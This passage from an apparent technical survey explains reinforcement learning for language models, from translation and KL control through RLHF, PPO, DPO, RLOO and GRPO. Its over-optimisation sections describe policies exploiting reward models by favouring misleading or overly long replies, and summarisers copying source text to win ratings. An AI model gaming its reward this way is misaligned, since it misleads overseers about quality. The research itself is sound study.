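Google's researchers offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was small, and BLEU may not match what people value. As a rough guide, ratings in the table rose by about 0.18 per BLEU point between the phrase-based and neural systems. At that rate, reinforcement learning's 0.81-point BLEU gain should have added about 0.14 to the average rating. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two averages of 500 independent ratings would have a standard error of about 0.06. The test could therefore have missed a real improvement of that size, though not easily. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because of this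 doubt.

Later results in translation were mixed. Wu, Tian and colleagues found training unstable in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), but with careful choices they achieved the best result at the time on a Chinese–English benchmark. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that reinforcement learning had difficulty improving on newer, stronger systems.

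### Does the reward matter?

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the reward caused the gains. They trained a German–English system with REINFORCE and a BLEU-based reward, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, the score rose to 30.72.

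A constant reward contains no information, and its average update is zero because scores average to zero. It can still change a model after a limited number of updates. In the two-reply example, where A has a probability of 0.8, 80 per cent of updates with a constant reward make A more probable. Each of the other 20 per cent lowers A's probability by a larger amount, but a translation system rarely samples from exactly the same context more than a few times. Most contexts may therefore receive only updates that favour the word that was already most probable.

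Choshen and colleagues called this the *peakiness effect*. In their translation system, the average entropy of the next-word distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82 during training. Other researchers had already found that sharper distributions can improve scores for generated text. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline that made the expected reward zero, their system did not learn, which also suggested that the information in the reward had not caused the improvement.

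They also simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. Choosing the best token gave a reward of 2, choosing any of the ten tokens that were initially most probable gave 1, and choosing any other token gave 0. REINFORCE made the best token the most probable within 100,000 steps only if that token started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real system, when the correct token was not already first, it was fourth or lower about half of the time. Reinforcement learning could therefore correct errors when the correct token was already ranked close to first, but few others.

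Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* with experiments in two settings. In the first, the model had already been trained with supervision on the same TED talk subtitles used for reinforcement learning. In the second, it had been trained on a different dataset, WMT15, and had to adapt to the talks. They also tested *minimum risk training*, a related method that compares several sampled translations at once. All scores are BLEU.

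| Training | Same data | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Supervised training on the talks | – | 29.38 |

In the new domain, the constant reward sharpened the distributions more than the BLEU reward did but produced no improvement. A lower learning rate gained only 0.09 points. Peakiness therefore can't explain the gains in this domain. Subtracting a baseline, which allows negative updates, added almost two points.

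The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Choshen and colleagues used the same data for supervised training and reinforcement learning, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found only small gains in that case. A model can learn more from a reward that contains information it has not yet learned. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agreed that all these methods would fail from a random start. But they also found that a baseline and more random sampling moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, so the limits that Choshen and colleagues observed depend partly on how the model explores.

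### Learning from ratings instead of reference translations

The new-domain experiment imitated a situation in which people can judge a translation but nobody has written a correct one. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler had already studied this problem in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017). Their system produced a translation and received a score for it, without seeing the correct translation or the scores of alternatives. This setting is called *bandit* learning, after a gambler who learns only what the chosen slot machine pays. The researchers simulated the scores using reference translations. With control variates to reduce the variance, the method gained up to 5.89 BLEU points when adapting to a new domain.

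People rate less consistently than a formula does, so Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, distorted their simulated ratings. They rounded the ratings to a few levels, added random variation, and skewed them to imitate harsh or generous raters. Their actor–critic algorithm still improved standard translation metrics.

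*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (2018) examined about 148,000 star ratings that eBay users had given to 69,412 translated product titles, and found no correlation between the average user rating and the ratings of experts (−0.05). Experts tended to agree with high user ratings but not with low ones. This mismatch is a harder problem than random noise, which averages out over many ratings. A policy trained on ratings that measure something other than translation quality will learn to improve that other thing.

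### Staying close to the pretrained model

Google's supervised term discouraged its system from drifting too far while it pursued BLEU, but the term required reference translations. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques and colleagues used the pretrained model itself as the anchor. Their objective for a new policy q is to maximise

E_q[r(τ)] / c − D_KL(q ‖ p),

where p is the pretrained model, τ is a complete sequence and c sets how much the reward counts. The approach comes from a branch of control theory known as *KL control*.

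The best policy has a simple form. Let

q*(τ) = p(τ) e^(r(τ)/c) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives log Z − D_KL(q ‖ q*), which is largest when q equals q*. The solution is therefore the pretrained distribution, reweighted by reward.

Suppose a pretrained music model generates melody A with probability 0.9 and melody B with probability 0.1, and the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A. The best policy generates B with probability 0.23 when c = 1 and 0.86 when c = 0.25. Without the penalty, it would always generate B. The penalty also discourages sequences that score well but look nothing like the training data. If the pretrained model assigns a sequence a probability a billion times lower than that of an ordinary one, the sequence's reward must be about 21c higher for the best policy to generate both with equal probability.

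Jaques and colleagues applied the method to melodies and to molecules written as strings of symbols. They optimised the objective with temporal-difference methods, not REINFORCE. Multiplying the objective by c gives expected reward minus c times the KL divergence. RLHF later used this form, with β in place of c.

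## Policy gradients trained on human preferences

A policy-gradient update needs a number for each sampled action, and a person can supply that number. Researchers first tried this with robots and games. In 2017, one group used a person's signals directly in the update, while another trained a network to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the reward. RLHF for language models developed from the second approach.

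### Human signals as advantages

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, began by studying how people teach. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, and to rate each step from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour so that in the last of three episodes it always took an "alright" route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary.

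Participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if their dog had earlier walked straight through the forbidden cells, and −10.8 if it had earlier taken the best route. An advantage can explain this difference because it depends on the current policy, whereas a fixed reward would be the same for the same step. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The middle action has an advantage of 0.5 under a policy that always picks the worst action and −0.5 under one that always picks the best.

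The participants' feedback only partly matches the advantage. When a dog repeats its usual behaviour, the advantage is zero, but participants who had already seen the "alright" route twice gave its first step an average score of −18.3.

The resulting algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the person's feedback f in the update

Δθ = α f ∇log π_θ(a | s).

This update is REINFORCE with f in place of reward minus baseline. If f equals the advantage, the average update follows the policy gradient and the program needs no critic. In practice, the program replaces the score with an eligibility trace, so that one signal affects several recent actions. It also applies each signal to actions from about 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

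Using COACH, a trainer taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in less than two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer gave feedback by pressing buttons worth +1, +4 or −1. The paper reports training times but not the number of signals. With TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as examples of a reward function, the robot learned only the three behaviours that didn't build on earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the researchers, so the experiment shows that COACH can work but is weak evidence of how well it would work for ordinary users.

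Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave suboptimally even when the feedback does consist of advantages. They proposed an episodic version and proved that it converges.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

COACH needs a person to watch all of training, which is impractical for deep reinforcement learning because it can require thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a reward model. People watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and its output became the reward for every step, including the great majority that nobody watched.

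The reward model assumes that the probability of preferring one clip depends on the difference between their total rewards:

P(1 preferred to 2) = e^(r_1) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2)) = σ(r_1 − r_2),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952 and closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l),

where r_w is the reward of the preferred option and r_l the reward of the other.

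The same loss works for text. Suppose the reward model scores one reply 1.5 and another 0.5. It then predicts a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, that a person will prefer the first. If the person does, the loss is 0.31. If the person prefers the other reply, the loss is 1.31 and the gradient with respect to the score difference has magnitude 0.73 instead of 0.27, so unexpected judgements change the network more.

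Adding 100 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Developers usually shift them before reinforcement learning, for example so that the scores of human-written replies average zero. This shift acts as a constant baseline in the policy gradient.

Christiano and colleagues could have used any reinforcement learning algorithm to optimise the learned reward. They preferred policy-gradient methods because they wanted an algorithm that could tolerate the reward changing as new comparisons arrived. They used TRPO for simulated robots and A2C for Atari games.

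On eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated, error-free ones to equally efficient. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

Results were mixed on seven Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert. On Enduro, a driving game, it beat a standard actor–critic method trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

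A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. Nobody had written a reward function for a backflip, so there was no score to compare the result with.

The comparisons had to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies.

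### From robots to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method at OpenAI to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They initialised both the policy and the reward model from the language model, added the KL penalty that Jaques and colleagues had used for melodies, and replaced TRPO with PPO. The reward for a reply y to a prompt x was

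R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where r is the reward model's score and π_ref is the frozen reference model.

In one set of tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a given style. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and chose the best. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88 per cent of the time when the goal was positive sentiment, and 86 per cent when it was vivid description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

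Labellers judged only the style of the text, so its coherence depended on the KL penalty. Without the penalty, a model trained on an automatic sentiment score wrote strings such as "easily easily easily".

Summarisation was less successful, although the preference figures look better. With 60,000 labels, people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of news articles. But 98 per cent of the sentences in its news summaries were copied whole from the source. People also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries, by 55 to 45 per cent for Reddit and 60 to 40 for news. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are easy to check. Training had raised the reward that labellers gave, but that reward did not measure the quality the researchers wanted.

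A bug in the same project caused a much worse mismatch when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while training favoured the text that people rated lowest. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocuous. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller stop a run.

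The optimisation itself had worked, because a policy-gradient update multiplies the score by whatever number the program supplies. With rewards of −11 and −10 instead of 11 and 10, the two-reply model would learn to write B just as reliably.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summarizing Reddit posts with larger models and better labels. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labellers closely, and checked how often labellers agreed with the researchers (77 per cent of the time on one subset). The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

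In "Learning to summarize from human feedback", people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on preferences reached about 65 per cent after correcting for summary length. The researchers didn't spend the same amount of labelling time on writing good examples for the supervised model, so the comparison doesn't show that collecting preferences is a better use of that time than collecting demonstrations.

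*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. Its InstructGPT models had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example replies for fine-tuning GPT-3 and ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine replies at once, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

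Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of this gain came from training on the example replies. Labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73 per cent of the time to a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on those examples. This figure is a better measure of what the comparisons and PPO added.

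Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to a conversational assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful replies for the harmlessness data, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022). Models whose reward was defined by the helpfulness data alone were far easier to provoke than models whose reward was defined by both sets, which were still very helpful.

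### One training step

PPO-based RLHF keeps four networks in memory: the policy, a *value network* (or critic) trained alongside it, a frozen reference model, and a frozen reward model. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and reference model had 175 billion parameters each, and the value network and reward model had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion.

The following step uses a three-token reply. The settings β = 0.05, γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 come from Stiennon and colleagues, and the clip width ε = 0.2 comes from InstructGPT.

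1. The policy generates a reply to a prompt, and the program stores the probability of each token.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and the reply and gives a score, here 1.2.
3. The reference model computes its own probability for each token. The program multiplies each log-ratio by β and subtracts it from that token's reward. The score of 1.2 counts only at the last token.
4. The program combines these rewards with the critic's predictions to get the temporal-difference errors, and from them the advantages, using generalized advantage estimation.
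5. The program updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective and moves the critic's predictions towards the observed returns.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the policy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Log-ratio | 0.22 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.011 | −0.055 | 1.2 |
| Critic's prediction before the token | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
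| Temporal-difference error | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.2 |
| Advantage | 0.312 | 0.235 | 0.2 |

The reply's total reward is 1.2 − 0.05 × 1.32, or about 1.13. All three advantages are positive because the critic's estimate at the start was only 0.8, so the update makes every token more probable. The penalty is largest for the second token, because the policy already gives it three times the probability that the reference model does.

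The clip removes the gradient for the first token once its probability passes 0.6, and for the second once its probability passes 0.72. It can never remove the gradient for the third token, because that token's probability would have to exceed 1.08.

In practice, a step uses hundreds of replies. InstructGPT's training program generated 512 at a time, split them into eight groups and made one update per group. It then discarded the replies and repeated the process with new ones, for about 500 rounds in all.

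Ziegler and colleagues had earlier used shared parameters for the policy and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues compared this with separate networks, which reached a higher reward. Early updates to a shared critic can damage the pretrained policy. A separate critic avoids this and can start as a copy of the reward model, but it takes more memory.

### Two different limits on drift

PPO's clip and the KL penalty both discourage the policy from moving too far, but they measure from different starting points. The clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch. Because that version changes with every batch, the clip does not limit the total distance. A token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.38 over 20 batches, increasing by 20 per cent in each, without ever passing the clip's threshold.

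The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model. After those 20 batches, the token's log-ratio is 3.65, and with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.18 each time the token appears. This penalty doesn't control the size of a single update. The program treats it as a constant once the reply is written, so a sudden jump in the policy affects the penalty only in the next batch.

Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training, by at most 2 per cent per step. Unlike the adaptive penalty in the PPO paper, theirs had a target for the divergence from the reference model. They aimed for 6 nats in the description task and 10 in the sentiment task. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

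Even with both limits, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Increasing β lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the lost performance. Adding next-word prediction on GPT-3's original training text worked better, though some losses remained.

### The optimal policy, and how DPO uses it

As in the work of Jaques and colleagues on melodies, the best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward. With β in place of c, the best policy for a prompt x is

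π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to check how close PPO came to the optimal policy. For an automatic sentiment reward, they estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After two million training continuations, PPO's reward was still well below the optimum at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

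The formula also shows that the usual penalties are weak. If one reply scores 1 higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^(1/β). For β = 0.05 this is about 485 million, yet people prefer the higher-scoring reply only 73 per cent of the time. Policies trained with such a β probably stop far short of the optimum, so the length of training also limits how far they drift.

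*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips reinforcement learning. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes it as training the policy with a loss built from the Bradley–Terry model. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, and in this difference the term β log Z(x) cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training, π_θ, gives

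loss = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ),

where y_w is the preferred reply and y_l the other. Every term is a probability that the program can compute for replies it already has. DPO therefore needs no new samples, no separate reward model and no critic, only the policy and the reference model.

Suppose β = 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected reply. The difference in implied rewards is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or 0.14, so the model predicts the human choice with probability 0.53. The gradient continues to raise the log-probability of the preferred reply and lower that of the rejected reply.

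DPO and RLHF would reach the same policy if both perfectly fit unlimited comparisons covering all replies. With a fixed dataset they can differ, because DPO never tests the replies that the new policy would write. Its loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even when both replies become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability then goes to replies that nobody has compared.

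### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model is accurate mainly for replies like those in its training data. Optimisation changes the replies and favours those whose scores are too high.

The optimal-policy formula shows how this happens. Suppose the reference model writes an ordinary reply 89.9 per cent of the time, a good one 10 per cent, and a misleading one 0.1 per cent. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −2, respectively. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the misleading reply a 3. The table shows the optimal policy for three penalties.

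| Penalty | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| β = 0.25 | 6.55 | 2.92 | −1.89 |

At first the policy mostly shifts towards good replies, and the true quality doubles. As the penalty weakens, the policy comes to produce mostly misleading replies, which were originally so rare that a test of the reward model on ordinary samples would hardly have detected them.

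Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern with people. They trained policies against an early reward model with different values of β and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers' preference for the summaries fell short of what the reward model predicted, and eventually it declined as predicted quality rose.

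Their later reward models still had a bias toward longer summaries that a policy could exploit. When a human edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

Over-optimisation also occurs without PPO. Stiennon and colleagues tried *best-of-N* sampling, which generates N summaries and keeps the highest-scoring one. When they used the ROUGE metric as the score, quality peaked at a smaller N and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

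At the same average reward, best-of-N and PPO gave summaries of similar quality, but PPO had a larger KL divergence from the supervised model. The KL divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 6.6 nats for N = 2,048, whereas one of the over-optimised PPO policies had reached 250 nats. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to different amounts of over-optimisation in different methods.

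Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the full curve without the cost of human labels. A large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled the data for smaller reward models, which then supplied the reward for training. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning approximately followed

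d (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. If a is three times b, the peak is at d = 7.4, or a KL divergence of about 55 nats. In their experiments, a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The policy moved less far along the curve but did not reach a higher one.

### Was PPO chosen or inherited?

The OpenAI papers contain little evidence for choosing PPO over other policy-gradient methods. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used TRPO and A2C, and said they chose policy-gradient methods because the reward kept changing. Ziegler and colleagues then used the PPO code from OpenAI's library, mostly with its default settings, and gave no reason for choosing it. Stiennon and colleagues described their approach as similar to Ziegler's, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were following Stiennon's.

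The teams also overlapped. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four papers, and John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. PPO was already OpenAI's default, so the language-model researchers most likely inherited a method that worked and then tested other parts of the system. They compared reward models, amounts of data, KL penalties and separate critics, but did not report comparing PPO with REINFORCE.

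By then, the original reason for using policy gradients had also weakened. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during their online runs, but Stiennon and colleagues, and later Ouyang and colleagues, kept it fixed while training the policy, so the reward no longer changed during a run.

PPO's ability to reuse a batch many times also mattered less, since InstructGPT's training made only one pass over each batch. It made eight updates per batch, so the replies it trained on were at most seven updates old.

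Ouyang and colleagues wrote that many algorithms other than PPO might give even better results with the same data. Their suggestions included expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best outputs, and simpler methods that imitate the replies labellers preferred.

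## Replacing PPO's value network in language model training

PPO has to keep a value network in memory and train it alongside the policy. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at the AI company Cohere argued that RLHF rarely has the problems PPO was designed to solve. They replaced the value network with averages of observed rewards and got better results than PPO. The same year, the Chinese company DeepSeek published GRPO, which also drops the value network. Researchers now widely use GRPO to train language models to reason.

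### The argument against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF has little need for a value network because its initial policy already keeps variance low. A robot's policy usually starts out random, while RLHF starts from a pretrained and fine-tuned model that gives most of its probability to a few tokens at each step. Suppose a reply consists of 100 choices between two tokens, all controlled by one logistic parameter. If each choice is even, the variance of the summed score is 100 × 0.25 = 25. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 each time, the variance is about 1. Bootstrapping from a value network reduces variance but adds bias, so it isn't worthwhile if the variance is already low. Ahmadian and colleagues attributed REINFORCE's frequent earlier failures on text to random or weak starting models.

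They also pointed out that the reward model scores only complete replies, which leaves the KL penalty as the only signal for individual tokens. Adding a token to a text also has a completely predictable result, unlike moving a robot. They therefore treated the whole reply as one action, so no network has to estimate the value of an unfinished reply. However, a late reward doesn't by itself make such estimates useless. A chess game is also scored only at the end, and a good value function can still identify the losing move.

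Their remaining premise was that the policy changes slowly during RLHF. PPO's clip and importance ratios are meant for training on replies from a policy noticeably different from the current one, so they have little effect if each batch comes from nearly the current policy.

### What the experiments found

Ahmadian and colleagues first changed PPO one part at a time, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama model and Anthropic's dialogue data. They tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 for λ, the setting that determines how much generalized advantage estimation relies on the value network. Each increase in λ led to a higher reward, up to λ = 1, where the value network serves only as a baseline.

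Across all the datasets and models tested, PPO's clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss in an average batch. Removing it did not harm training and, if anything, slightly raised the reward.

They then compared complete methods on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each model's output against the dataset's reference summary or preferred reply. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, where k is the number of replies generated per prompt.

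| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| Leave-one-out, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient with a value network as baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
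| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

*Leave-one-out* REINFORCE uses the average reward of the other replies to the same prompt as each reply's baseline. On summaries, it beat PPO by 10.3 points with four replies per prompt (k = 4). Only 3.1 of those points came from replacing PPO with simple REINFORCE. The other 7.2 came from generating several replies per prompt and comparing them, which takes more computation.

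The value network helped little even as a baseline. A moving average of past rewards, which takes almost no computation, did slightly better on all three tests.

RAFT also generates k replies but trains only on the one with the highest reward. Leave-one-out beat it in every comparison with equal k. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell more than leave-one-out's, since an error in the ranking can make RAFT imitate the wrong reply.

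### Was PPO well tuned?

PPO's result on dialogue with Llama is suspiciously low. The PPO-trained model's replies averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for leave-one-out with k = 4 and 104.4 for DPO.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports much better results for PPO than Ahmadian and colleagues did on the same kind of dialogue data, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies to DPO's in 42 per cent of comparisons and DPO's in 30 per cent, with the rest tied. PPO also beat the dataset's preferred replies 57 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for Ahmadian and colleagues' version. The base models differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But Ahmadian and colleagues found DPO ahead of PPO, and the reversal suggests that their PPO could have performed better.

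The same study shows how much PPO depends on its settings. After supervised training, a 34-billion-parameter code model solved 38.6 per cent of introductory programming problems within five attempts. PPO with batches of 64 lowered this to 18.0 per cent. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4 per cent. These results show that PPO can improve on supervised training, but they also support Ahmadian and colleagues' complaint that it is hard to tune. The study did not test leave-one-out, so it can't show which method is better when both are well tuned.

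Ahmadian and colleagues did not check GPT-4's judgements against human judgements or study over-optimisation of the reward model. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and wrote short replies. A value network could be more useful in a long chain of reasoning, where one mistake can spoil thousands of later tokens.

### Comparing replies to the same prompt

Kool and colleagues proposed the leave-one-out estimator in 2019. It is usually called *RLOO*, for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". For k replies y_1, …, y_k with rewards r_1, …, r_k, the gradient estimate is

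(1/k) Σ_i [ r_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_(j≠i) r_j ] ∇log π_θ(y_i | x).

The replies are independent, so each one's baseline doesn't depend on that reply, and the estimate is unbiased.

In the two-reply example, the model writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Their rewards are 11 and 10, and their scores are 0.2 and −0.8. With k = 2, the model writes the same reply twice in 68 per cent of cases. Both advantages are then zero, and so is the estimate. In the other 32 per cent, A has an advantage of 1 and B of −1, which gives

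(1 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.8)) / 2 = 0.5.

The average is 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.16, which is the true gradient. The standard deviation is 0.23, compared with 2.9 for the average of two estimates without a baseline.

Larger groups are common in practice. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used leave-one-out to train models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, sampling 32 replies to each of two prompts per update. The reward was 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else.

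*ReMax*, published in 2023, subtracts the reward of the model's greedy reply from the reward of a sampled reply, as self-critical training did for image captions. In the two-reply example the greedy reply is A, so the estimate is zero when the model samples A and (10 − 11) × (−0.8) = 0.8 when it samples B. The average is again 0.16, but the standard deviation is 0.32. Like leave-one-out, ReMax generates two replies, but it trains on only one of them, so in this example it is noisier for the same amount of generation.

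### GRPO

DeepSeek introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) in its 2024 paper on the DeepSeekMath model. The method became popular in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. GRPO computes the advantage of each reply as

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_k)) / std(r_1, …, r_k),

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the reply receives this advantage. The objective is otherwise close to PPO's:

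(1/k) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min( ρ_(i,t) A_i, clip(ρ_(i,t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in reply i, and ρ_(i,t) is the importance ratio of token t in that reply. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective, whereas RLHF with PPO usually subtracts it from the reward.

The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) groups GRPO with ReMax and leave-one-out under REINFORCE, although GRPO uses PPO-style clipping.

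Dropping the value network saves the most memory when that network is a full copy of the policy. It would have saved little for the largest InstructGPT, whose value network had only 6 billion of the 362 billion parameters. Dropping the network also avoids the difficulty of training a language model to predict rewards, a task that Lambert notes has no established best practices.

Subtracting the group's own mean shrinks the average update, because each reply's reward is part of its own baseline. In the two-reply example with k = 2, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5 when the sampled replies differ, which gives an estimate of 0.25. The average estimate over all samples is 0.08 instead of 0.16.

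GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5 when the replies differ. The advantages become 1 and −1, and the average update rises to 0.16, which matches the true gradient only by coincidence. If A earned 20 instead of 11, the true gradient would be 1.6. The group's mean would be 15 and its standard deviation 5, so the advantages would still be 1 and −1 and the average update 0.16.

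The division therefore removes the scale of the reward, which can help when training includes tasks with different scoring systems. But a pair of replies with rewards of 11 and 10.99 gets the same advantages as a pair with rewards of 20 and 10, so a trivial difference counts as much as a large one.

### Difficulty bias

In 2025, Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO's division by the standard deviation favours some prompts over others. Suppose correct replies earn 1, incorrect ones earn 0, and a share p of the replies to a prompt are correct. Subtracting the mean gives each correct reply an advantage of 1 − p and each incorrect one an advantage of −p. Multiplying by their share of the group gives the correct replies a total weight of p(1 − p), and the incorrect replies have the same total weight with the opposite sign. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), changes the size of both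 weights to √(p(1 − p)).

| Correct replies | Weight without division | Weight with division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The division raises the weight of a prompt that the model solves 1 per cent of the time from about 1/25 to about 1/5 of the weight of one that it solves half the time. It does the same for prompts that the model solves 99 per cent of the time.

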